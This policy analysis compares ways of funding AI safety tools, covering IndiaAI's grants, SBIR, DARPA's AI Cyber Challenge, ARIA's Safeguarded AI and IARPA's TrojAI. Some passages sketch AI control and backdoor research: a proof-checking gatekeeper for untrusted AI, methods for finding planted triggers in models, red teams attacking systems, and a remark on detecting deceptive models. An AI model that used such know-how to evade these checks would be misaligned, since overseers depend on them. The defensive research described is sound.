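IndiaAI funds safety tools through open calls under the Safe & Trusted AI pillar of the national AI mission. It chose eight projects in the first round, on subjects that included algorithm auditing and machine unlearning, which makes a model forget particular data. The second round opened in December 2024, and IndiaAI's announcement set a deadline of 9 February 2025. It drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI selected five, as the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced that October:

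- Saakshya, from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), in Jodhpur and Madras, uses several AI agents to detect deepfakes.
- AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, looks for faked audio and video and for forged handwritten signatures.
- IIT Kharagpur is building a system to detect faked voices in real time.
- Digital Futures Lab and Karya are measuring gender bias in language models that advise on agriculture, and will publish the benchmark as a public good.
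- Anvil, from the company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad, attacks generative AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Fewer than one proposal in 80 succeeded, a much lower rate than in the British grant schemes. Applicants waited almost eight months for the result. If each proposal took ten working days to write, applicants spent more than 800 working days for every project chosen, or about three and a half years of one person's time.

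Only one of the five projects has a private limited company among its listed partners, although firms could apply and IndiaAI wanted practical tools. Only AI Vishleshak has a partner that is an obvious public-sector user, a forensic service. That service can supply real cases, reject a detector that is too slow and say what evidence a court will accept. The other deepfake teams may have users in mind, but a funder would want those users named before the first payment.

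By the end of July 2026 the government had approved 13 projects, matching the total of eight from one round and five from the other. The projects cover bias, unlearning, privacy, explainability and risk assessment as well as deepfake detection, according to a summary of the government's release in Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), though IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), reporting a minister's statement to parliament, described all 13 as deepfake detection projects.

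Approvals are a weak measure of a product's progress. IndiaAI also planned to put four of the eight first-round tools on AIKosha, its public portal, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Gets Real*. A public release lets others try a tool, but the government could learn more by reporting how many agencies use each one every week and what they have changed because of it.

The budget for this work is very small. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) puts the pillar's budget at ₹20.46 crore over five years, about 0.2% of the mission's total. The pillar also includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but even if the 13 projects received all the money, they would average less than ₹1.6 crore each.

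The mission as a whole has struggled to spend its money. Its annual budget fell from ₹2,000 crore in 2025–26 to ₹1,000 crore in 2026–27, according to a budget review by the same Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The ministry explained that it had used the mission's early phase to set up institutions and write guidelines. Twenty more safety projects at ₹1 crore each would cost 2% of the reduced budget, so the government could afford them if enough of the rejected proposals were good.

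### What a ₹1 crore award pays for

Stress testing was one of the themes of the second round, but none of the five winners is listed under it. IndiaAI has also issued a separate call on the subject. In IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, applicants must cover at least two of four areas:

- how a model copes with unfamiliar data, mixed languages and attempts to manipulate it;
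- how the whole system copes with surges in traffic, weak connections and failed components;
- whether it produces harmful outputs or works worse for some groups, such as speakers of smaller languages;
- whether it leaks data or lets an attacker copy the model.

An award is worth at most ₹1 crore (about $120,000) and lasts one year. Overhead and contingency can each take up at most 5% of the budget, and travel at most 10%. Winners can't use the money to buy workstations, servers or laptops, and IndiaAI doesn't supply computing power either. It rejects academic concept notes without deployable tools, benchmarks that nobody can reuse, and ordinary load testing that ignores how the AI behaves.

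The table shows one way to spend a full award. The salaries are assumptions. The computing line assumes the team rents four graphics processors all year at ₹65 an hour, the subsidised rate that the Press Information Bureau reports for the mission's computing scheme.

| Item | ₹ lakh |
|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 25 |
| Two software engineers at ₹12 lakh | 24 |
| Two junior researchers at ₹6 lakh | 12 |
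| Rented computing | 23 |
| Overhead | 5 |
| Contingency | 5 |
| Travel to users | 3 |
| Independent tester | 3 |
| Total | 100 |

The award therefore pays for about five people for a year, which is enough to turn an existing prototype into a usable tool but not to invent the method first. If the team had to pay three times the subsidised rate, computing would cost ₹68 lakh and leave enough for perhaps two engineers. A funder that wants AI tools tested on large models should offer computing as well as cash.

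The hardware ban stops teams from using a safety grant to equip a laboratory, and favours applicants who already have one. The overhead limit has a similar effect. A firm whose rent, insurance and accounts cost 15% of the project has to find ₹10 lakh elsewhere or relabel some of those costs. A comparable British call, the Alan Turing Institute's 2024 *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for AI security projects of three to six months, covered overheads in full and let teams charge for cloud computing. The institute used a research service agreement and wanted theorists to lead the projects, so it was buying analysis more than products.

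Indian citizens or people of Indian origin must hold at least 51% of an applicant company's shares, and the company can't be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. This rule keeps public money in Indian-owned firms, which matters for tools that will probe government systems. It also excludes startups that have sold most of their shares to foreign investors, though these may be the ones with enough money to maintain a product for five years.

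IndiaAI's call is more specific about spending than about how the tools will be used. Teams must describe an adoption strategy and measurable milestones, and winners must submit audited accounts. Winners keep the intellectual property, subject to certain government rights and publication conditions. But the call does not name a buyer, set an acceptance test or require maintenance after the year ends. IndiaAI could add all three without raising the funding ceiling by requiring a letter from an agency that will run the tool and paying the last ₹15 lakh only after that agency has accepted it.

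### Small early awards and large later ones

The best evidence on grants to small firms comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme the US Congress created in 1982. Eleven federal agencies must spend a fixed share of their outside research budgets on it. A company first wins a small award to show that an idea works and can then compete for a much larger one to develop it. The government takes no equity in the company and does not require it to pay part of the project's cost.

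Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied more than 4,500 firms that applied for energy awards between 1995 and 2013. The competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cut-off would fall. Howell compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, as Bruhn and McKenzie did with the Polish consortia.

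| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2013 | Up to $150,000 for nine months | Up to $1 million over two years |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 2.5 times as many | About twice as many |
| Employees | 19% more | No clear effect |
| Payroll | 29% more | No clear effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No clear effect |

The size of the patent effect depends on the statistical model. When Howell used the logarithm of the patent count, each phase raised patents by only about 30%. The second-phase award still had no more effect than the first-phase award, which cost less than a sixth as much. The second-phase estimates are less reliable because each competition had too few applicants to compare firms at the cut-off, so Howell compared winners with losers. If officials picked the better firms, this method would exaggerate the benefit of the larger award, which makes its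 weak results more striking.

An early award helps most when nobody can yet tell whether a technology works. Investors find new energy technologies hard to assess, and a startup has little collateral to offer a bank. The first phase pays for "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology", according to Howell, quoted by the American think tank ITIF (2017). *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that winning an award raised a firm's chance of receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concludes that this effect probably didn't come from investors treating the award as a government seal of approval.

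Many of the strongest firms never apply for second-phase funding. In the energy programme, 37% of first-phase winners did not apply for the larger award. Of these, 19% had raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8% of those that did apply. Some had sold too much of the company to remain eligible, and others found the paperwork too slow once they had private money. Some had used the $150,000 first-phase award to learn that their idea didn't work, which is also a useful result.

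In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first-phase awards and $112 million on 111 second-phase awards. Howell estimates that moving all the second-phase money to the first phase would have funded about 750 more small awards and multiplied the programme's effect on patents by about 2.5. Howell doesn't recommend this, because some firms might never apply without the hope of a larger award, and the second phase may pay for demonstration and sales work that patent counts miss.

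It makes sense to split funding for AI safety tools into small initial awards and larger follow-up awards. Giving India's five second-round winners ₹1 crore each would cost ₹5 crore. For the same sum, IndiaAI could give 25 teams ₹10 lakh each for three months, test all their tools on the same planted faults, and give the best five another ₹50 lakh each. It would then award the larger grants based on how well the tools work instead of on a 20-page form. This only works if applying is easy. Founders and investors told Howell that an American application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work, which would be far too much for a three-month award.

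### Who should choose the problem

Officials can specify the product they want or let firms propose one. The US Air Force did both at once, and *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. In the conventional SBIR competitions, officials set narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. Both types of competition used the same selection process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal.

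The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues again compared firms on either side of the cut-off. Winning an open award raised the chance of

- a later defence contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, against an average of about 17%;
- venture capital by 12 points, against about 7%;
- a patent by 8.9 points, against about 11%.

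Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these. It did make a firm more likely to win another SBIR award.

Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Openness helped even firms that had applied to conventional competitions before, and among conventional competitions, those with less specific topics also led to more patents. Howell and colleagues suggest that firms knew of technologies that the Air Force hadn't heard of, and could use a small award to show investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, a weapons startup, won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

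An AI safety institute can copy the Air Force's open topics more easily than its role as a customer. The Air Force can follow a successful pilot with a large order, whereas a research funder can offer only another grant. Open topics also tempt firms to relabel their existing products as safety products. A funder can guard against this by specifying the test and letting firms choose the method. For example, it could offer to pay for anything that finds planted faults in a Hindi-English chatbot, whether it uses another language model, a set of rules or human testers.

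### Prizes and the AI Cyber Challenge

A prize takes this idea furthest, since the organiser specifies only the result. The largest recent example close to AI security is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with the American health research agency ARPA-H. Entrants used AI to secure ordinary software, not to secure AI systems against attack, so the challenge offers more lessons about running a contest than about making AI safe.

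Each team built a system to find and repair flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, written in C and Java, that hospitals, utilities and others depend on. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to three times as many for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working. Late answers earned less, and inaccurate ones lowered the score. Each system had a fixed budget for cloud computing and language models, so a team couldn't win simply by spending more.

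The prize money came to $29.5 million, and teams received 71% of it before the final. DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each through SBIR so that they could afford to take part. Seven finalists then won $2 million each at the semi-final in August 2024, and the remaining $8.5 million depended on the final. The contest worked much like a staged grant scheme with a public test at each stage, so small firms didn't have to carry the whole cost until the end.

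DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, an American security company that had received one of the starting awards, came second with $3 million, and Theori, a security firm with offices in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. The seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. A year earlier, the semi-finalists had found 22 and repaired 15. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs. Each task cost about $152 on average.

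The 18 real flaws are the best evidence that the systems had learned to do more than win a competition. But they don't prove that the systems would help software maintainers, who may receive a large number of reports and have to check every proposed repair.

The finalists' systems have been hard to adopt since the contest. The teams published them as open-source software, and DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to help teams adapt them to software in critical infrastructure. But the systems had been built for the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed afterwards. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper that came out of Team Atlanta's work, describes the published systems as largely unusable outside the original teams and presents a common framework for running them on ordinary computers. The researchers used this framework to run the winning system and found ten previously unknown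 bugs in eight open-source projects.

This is modest use for such a successful contest, and an inexpensive rule change might have increased it. An organiser could reserve a tenth of the prize fund, $2.95 million here, for teams whose system a software maintainer still runs a year later. It could also require an outsider to install each system before the final.

Contests would suit some AI security problems. In TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, organisers hid triggers in AI models and scored detectors on whether they found the triggers. A prize for detecting deception would be much harder to run. Organisers can train a model to deceive in a way they understand, but a detector that catches it may miss deception that arises differently.

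### Promising to buy before the product exists

In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if the product meets a specification. Several suppliers can qualify, and they earn money only as customers take the product. Advance purchases suit tools better than prizes do because they reward continued use.

The best-known case is a 2009 commitment by five countries and the Gates Foundation to spend $1.5 billion on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suppliers received a higher price for their early doses and agreed to sell later ones for no more than $3.50 each. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) found that these vaccines reached normal coverage in poor countries about five years sooner than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. One comparison between two vaccines can't establish that the commitment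 caused the difference. The pneumococcal vaccines were also already in late-stage development, so the commitment mainly encouraged companies to build factories, and it provides little evidence about whether such funding can lead to new inventions.

Deepfake detectors are at a similar stage. India could promise 20 forensic laboratories ₹20 lakh a year each for three years, to spend on any detector that passes an independent test. The programme would cost at most ₹12 crore, and nothing if no detector passed. Each laboratory would choose its own supplier and could switch after a year, so companies would have to keep their detectors up to date.

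A small company can hire engineers based on a government's promise to buy its product only if it believes the government will pay. India halved the IndiaAI Mission's budget in a single year, which would give any supplier reason to doubt such a promise. The vaccine donors dealt with this problem by having the World Bank back their pledges. A national government could sign binding contracts or put the money in a separate account. Even then, a new firm may need a small grant to get its product to the test, so advance purchase works best as a replacement for the large later award.

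### Where quick results mislead

Product funding has an advantage over academic grants because it gives ministers something they can inspect within a year or two, and auditors can compare a tool with its specification. But having a product to inspect can also make a programme look better than it is.

Some firms become good at winning grants but sell little. Seven companies in Howell's data each submitted more than 50 applications, and officials were already sceptical of such "SBIR mills". Each earlier award a company had won from the energy department reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by about 20%.

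*Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, defends repeat winners on the grounds that firms need years to learn how to work with defence laboratories, contracting officers and large contractors, and that participants in the defence programme eventually attract more than four dollars of other defence money for every SBIR dollar. The article draws on official reviews in which its three writers took part. The four-to-one figure doesn't show what the same firms would have earned without SBIR, a question Howell's comparison does address for energy firms. When Congress renewed SBIR in April 2026, after letting it lapse for more than six months, it responded to the issue of repeat winners by telling agencies to limit the number of proposals from each applicant.

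A limit on proposals is crude, because it is the same for a firm with five useful products as for a firm with none. An AI safety funder could instead require any company seeking a third award to show that someone other than a research funder has paid for the result of an earlier award. If only public agencies use the tool, a signed statement from one that runs it could serve instead.

New models can also make a tool obsolete before anyone uses it. IndiaAI chose deepfake detection as a theme in December 2024. A one-year project that began when the government announced the winners would have finished in October 2026, 22 months after the theme was chosen, and by then the fakes in circulation came from different generators. The detector might pass a test based on the original specification but miss most new fakes. Buyers should therefore specify "the five most widely used generators at the time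 of the test" instead of naming them in advance. They should also prefer tools whose parts a user can replace, because a detector's trained weights may not last a year, while a set of planted faults and a scoring method can remain useful through several models.

Public money can pay for work that a firm would have done anyway, and this is the hardest cost to see. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, concluded that SBIR awards displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell's results suggest that the effect depends on the firm's age. Among companies up to two years old, winners produced 12 times as many patents in the following three years as they otherwise would have. Among older companies, Howell found no statistically clear effect. A grant is more likely to change what a young firm does, but a young firm is also more likely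 to close and leave the buyer without support.

Companies already sell tools for attacking language models to find their weaknesses, so a funder of a project like Anvil should ask what the product would lack without the grant. Suppose a firm would build an English version anyway, and adding tests for Tamil, Bengali and mixed Hindi-English would cost ₹30 lakh. The government should offer that amount, test the product separately in those languages, and leave the rest of it to the firm and its customers.

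## Running large mission programmes

Some goals need several teams whose work fits together, which separate grants and product contracts rarely achieve. Governments have run missions of this kind on trustworthy AI in two ways. In one, a programme director draws up a single plan, pays many teams to carry out parts of it, and drops the parts that stop being useful. In the other, companies and research institutes form a consortium around a shared national goal and divide the work and the cost. A director can change the plan within a week, but the programme then depends on one person's judgment. A consortium keeps industrial users involved, but partners find it hard to stop work that another partner wants.

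### How the programme-director model works

DARPA developed the director model, and agencies for energy, health and general science have copied it. *Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, identifies the model's key elements as administrative flexibility and directors with the authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects.

The agency typically hires a scientist or engineer to direct the programme for three to five years. The director spends months talking to researchers, then writes a plan that explains the programme's goal, why it may now be possible and how success will be judged. Once the head of the agency approves the plan and the budget, the director issues calls for proposals and picks the teams. Outside reviewers only advise. Limited terms give directors a reason to hurry and little reason to protect old projects, although some directors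 leave before the results arrive. Eric Lander, then the White House science adviser, proposed the health agency ARPA-H in 2021. His proposal copied the limited terms and the freedom to start and stop funding "at a moment's notice", according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*.

Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, described its methods to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). Programme directors ask every quarter whether each project is still likely to contribute to the programme. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on cheaper AI computing, concluded within six months that two projects were not what they had seemed, and ARIA moved to close them. ARIA's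 *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that it later doubled its investment in the same programme, so the closures were not a sign that the programme was failing.

Gur also told MPs that ARIA does not let committees make final decisions, because a committee tends towards whatever its most cautious members will accept. For a controversial programme on cooling the climate, ARIA appointed a panel of international experts. They can see all project information, advise on proposals and publish their concerns without permission, but they can't stop a project. An AI safety mission could use a similar panel, especially at an agency that is exempt from freedom-of-information law.

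A director who can stop work also needs permission to leave money unspent, because a department that loses whatever it hasn't spent by March has an incentive to continue weak projects. ARIA spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million that Parliament authorised for 2025–26, 17% less than the limit, and says it doesn't try to spend the full amount.

### Evidence from ARPA-E

The best evidence on the model comes from ARPA-E, the American energy agency that copied DARPA. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare the proposals its directors chose with those that reviewers scored highest on average. The directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Averaging scores tends to eliminate such proposals, so individual discretion changes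 what gets funded.

It's harder to show that the different choices led to better businesses. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed start-ups that received the agency's first awards in 2010. They compared 25 of these companies with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. The ARPA-E companies patented at twice the rate of similar firms, while start-ups funded by other government programmes had no such advantage, according to UMass Amherst.

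Goldstein and colleagues then looked at survival to 2019, acquisitions, stock-market listings and venture capital. The ARPA-E firms did better than applicants the agency had rejected, but no better than clean-energy start-ups in general. In eeNews Europe's *Call for UK cleantech version of ARPA*, Goldstein interprets this as the agency helping firms with riskier technology to do as well as safer ones. That would be a real benefit, but the results could also be explained by directors choosing good inventors and adding little to their commercial prospects.

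Twenty-five firms is also a very small sample. If 30% of ordinary start-ups succeeded, about seven or eight of the 25 would succeed at the same rate, and about 12 would have to succeed before a statistical test clearly showed a difference. The study therefore rules out a huge commercial effect but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

Goldstein warned in a University of Cambridge statement that there is "no evidence to suggest this model would work well" as a general science fund. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues also limit the model to mission-oriented research on technologies at the bottom of an S-curve, in fields where the existing system funds good ideas badly. On an S-curve, performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures. A director can do most in the first stage, when a few million pounds may show that something works. Once companies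 expect rapid improvement, they will pay for the work themselves. AI can move a field from one stage to the next during a single programme, as ARIA discovered.

### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use very capable AI systems in areas such as power grids and supply chains without having to trust the AI. The programme would build a "gatekeeper" that allowed an AI system to act only if a computer could verify a proof that the action was safe.

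Experts, helped by AI assistants, would first write the model of the world and the safety limits that such a proof needs. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure environment, would then design a controller and a certificate, which is evidence that the controller obeys the limits. Finding a certificate can be very hard even when checking one is easy, just as finding the factors of 8,051 takes a while but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. The checker can therefore be small and simple even if nobody understands the AI system that found the certificate.

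One kind of certificate, a barrier function, gives every possible state *x* of a system a number *B*(*x*). The checker has to confirm three things:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every state in which the system can start;
- *B*(*x*) > 0 in every dangerous state;
- from any state with *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, the controller's next step leads to another state with *B*(*x*) ≤ 0.

If all three hold, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 litres and a pump adds at most 5 litres a minute. Each minute, a controller checks the level and keeps the pump off for that minute if the level is above 90. Take *B* = level − 95 and start with the tank at or below 95. From 90 litres or less, one minute's pumping can't take the level past 95, and above 90 the pump stays off, so the tank never overflows in the model. A real tank could still overflow if rain got in and the model left out rain.

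Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas: tools, machine learning and applications. The tools area began with 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, which were to produce a single mathematical language for describing systems and limits. ARIA then offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to turn the language into usable software. The call for that work, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), promised 27 or 30 months of funding, with a stage gate after 12 months. At the gate, ARIA would judge whether the teams had understood what users needed and tested a few early designs, and it would close projects with no viable way forward.

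The largest single award was for machine learning. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation that would adapt frontier models for the gatekeeper. Because the result might be dangerous if misused, the organisation needed exceptional security and a sound process for deciding what to release. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for this part, offered a total of £1 million in the first phase to up to five teams, each equivalent to one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a technical plan and designing the organisation. The main award was open to anyone, including teams without first-phase funding, and ARIA reserved the right to choose nobody. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

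### How ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA stopped the competition close to that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would probably "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began.

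Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would probably select no one. One of them, the chief technology officer Ant Rowstron, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Gur approved it on a call. By this account, a handful of people cancelled almost a third of the programme in a few conversations. A research council would probably have finished the competition, convened a panel and taken months to reach the same result.

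Ammann gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme plan of May 2026. The original programme was meant to help build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. That agreement had become less likely, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient instead.

The first reason is strong as far as the technology goes. Spending two years adapting one generation of models would have been a poor use of £18 million if the next generation could do the job unaided. But the non-profit was also supposed to work out how to govern a dangerous capability, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and take over maintenance of the programme's software in 2027, and better models from companies don't do any of that. Ammann lists long-term maintenance of the open-source tools among the questions ARIA still has to answer.

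The software teams also lost a customer, the machine-learning organisation, which would have approved their initial requirements in May 2026 under the April 2025 timetable. When a director removes one part of a plan, somebody has to check which other parts relied on it, a problem that rarely arises with separate grants.

Applicants bore some of the cost too. ARIA's £1 million covered preparation by at most five teams, and others could have been preparing bids at their own expense. If ten unfunded teams had each spent 40 days on a bid, their lost time would have been worth £120,000 at £300 a day, less than 1% of the planned award. An agency that wants to be able to cancel at the last minute could compensate unfunded teams from the money it saves, which would make it easier to attract good applicants next time.

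In its April call, ARIA asked applicants how their results would compare with general improvements in AI, so the agency already knew that progress elsewhere might overtake the work. It could also have published a threshold, such as a score on a test of formal reasoning, above which it would reconsider the award. Applicants would then have known what might end the competition, and the decision would have depended less on one director's impression.

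### What replaced it

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools area and widened that work from physical systems to software, hardware and scientific models. It then cancelled the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and transport, but let existing projects finish. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, that phase had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and AI progress had disproved this. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

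| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects contributing to one mathematical language | A smaller core; ARIA lists at least seven projects as closed |
| Software tools | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Wider scope, with the £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Products or pilots in two to four areas by the end of 2027 | £20 million call for cybersecurity |

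The new application work aims to produce software that attackers can't break into. ARIA's 20 May call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered about £2.5–3.5 million each to three to six "blue teams", which build security-critical components and prove that these have certain properties. It offered £2–3 million to a single "red team", which tries to break the components. The same organisation can't do both jobs. ARIA funds the blue teams on research terms and hires the red team on commercial service terms. This makes sense because ARIA can specify a week of testing in advance, but can't specify what research will discover.

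The teams work in eight-week sprints. They build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the builders study the attacks and agree the next target with ARIA. A project that runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for eight sprints. ARIA expects teams of two to four people and computing costs of up to £200,000 a sprint on average, so computing could cost £1.6 million over the project, about half of a typical award. India's awards for safety tools are much smaller, at ₹1 crore each.

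The short cycle deals with the problem that ended the £18 million award. If a new model makes a target too easy in March, the team can choose a harder one in April. But a week of attacks is a limited test. With six blue teams on the same timetable, the red team would have to attack six systems at once, whereas a hostile state could spend a year on one. ARIA should commission a longer attack on at least the best components before it encourages a water company to install them.

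### Reactions and results so far

The change of plan affected the theorists first. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (November 2025), a post by the mathematician John Baez, reported that Dalrymple had cut off all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left those teams free to do what they liked. One researcher was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' mathematical systems, which Baez called "a huge job". The reduced plan had a common software core, one general theory of how systems fit together, and some examples. Baez was an outside observer and warned that his account might contain errors. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven of the 22 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, although some of the seven may have ended as planned.

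Funding 22 theory teams and keeping a few is defensible if nobody could have known beforehand which theory would work. But it is an expensive way to learn that the theories are hard to combine. A director could have learned this sooner by asking every team to describe the same small system, such as the water tank, within three months and checking which descriptions worked together.

*Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) gives the view of a funding recipient, the company HASH, which leads the programme's research on how people and AI systems work together on proofs. HASH welcomed the new plan, but Vilkinsons, its founder, thinks the dropped research on building mathematical models of the world still matters. HASH is continuing to invest in that research, though it also sells modelling software and so has its own reasons to continue.

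The programme's results are still mostly foundational, and include published mathematics, open-source tools and early applications. There is no evidence yet that it has made a grid or hospital safer. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their processes. The theory teams were due to finish a 300-page account of the central framework in September 2026. According to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA will name the cybersecurity winners in the coming months and is keeping that call open for more builders.

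Meanwhile, a company has done some of what the new plan was meant to make possible. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. By comparison, verifying seL4, a 9,300-line operating system core, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA.

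Anthropic's results support Dalrymple's forecast that the capability would arrive without ARIA. They also weaken the case for ARIA's replacement, because the agency says its programmes should seek things unlikely to happen without its intervention. A government has less reason to pay for ordinary software proofs if AI companies and their partners produce them anyway. It still has a reason to fund independent attacks on verified software, models of processors and physical equipment, and tools that help people check whether a proof concerns the right property. ARIA could use its sprint reviews to move money towards these without cancelling anything.

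A separate ARIA programme of nearly £50 million is testing how AI agents can deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* shows that the programme's public testing arena has slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027. Even when directors have the authority to decide quickly, projects can still be held up by the time partners take to build.

### What two American programmes concluded about themselves

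DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to make AI systems explain their decisions to their users. Eleven teams developed methods, and others worked on the psychology of explanation and on evaluation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who included DARPA managers, reviewed the work in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). They counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies.

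People preferred AI systems that gave explanations, but the explanations didn't always help them perform better. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and they could make performance worse if they took too much effort to understand. They were most useful when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that there was no universal solution, since a developer and a pilot need different explanations. The programme produced an open-source toolkit and much better knowledge of how to test explanations, but not the general method for explaining AI that its original ambition might have suggested.

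IARPA's TrojAI programme on hidden triggers had a goal that was easier to test, because its organisers knew which models they had tampered with. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes two main ways to find triggers. One is to look for telltale patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Both could work, but the problem remains unsolved. Some models also had "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted but that closely resembled planted triggers, so it was unclear what counted as a clean model.

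The weight method also benefits from many examples of clean and poisoned models of the same type. Organisers can train hundreds of small models for this, but nobody will train hundreds of copies of a frontier model. Success in the programme's tests therefore may not carry over to frontier models.

By their own accounts, both programmes were worth running because they replaced vague hopes with specific findings about what works and when. But a minister who had promised "explainable AI by 2021" would have had to announce that the promise had not been met.

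### Industrial consortia in France and Germany

France and Germany organised their missions around companies that already wanted to put AI into safety-critical products. Both programmes began before chatbots became widespread and have since ended, so they are most useful as history.

Germany's KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance") ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Its 24 partners included carmakers, suppliers, universities and research institutes. Volkswagen led the consortium, with the Fraunhofer institute IAIS as deputy. The budget was about €41 million. The federal economics ministry paid roughly €19 million, or 47%, and the partners paid the rest.

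The consortium focused on how to show that a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images is safe enough for an automated car. An error rate alone can't show this, because errors in successive images aren't independent. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the errors were independent, the network would miss the pedestrian in all ten only once in 10²⁰ cases. But a dark coat that hides someone in the first image probably hides them in the next nine. The partners therefore listed known weaknesses of neural networks, developed ways to measure and reduce them, and generated artificial street scenes to test rare situations. They combined the results into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

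*Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), an open-access book, contains much of the research. Germany's carmakers have continued the work in a follow-up project, Safe AI Engineering, which began in 2025 and extends the approach to the whole life of an AI function, including monitoring on the road. In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in which it also asks manufacturers for a safety argument. This similarity doesn't show how much the original German project contributed to the specification.

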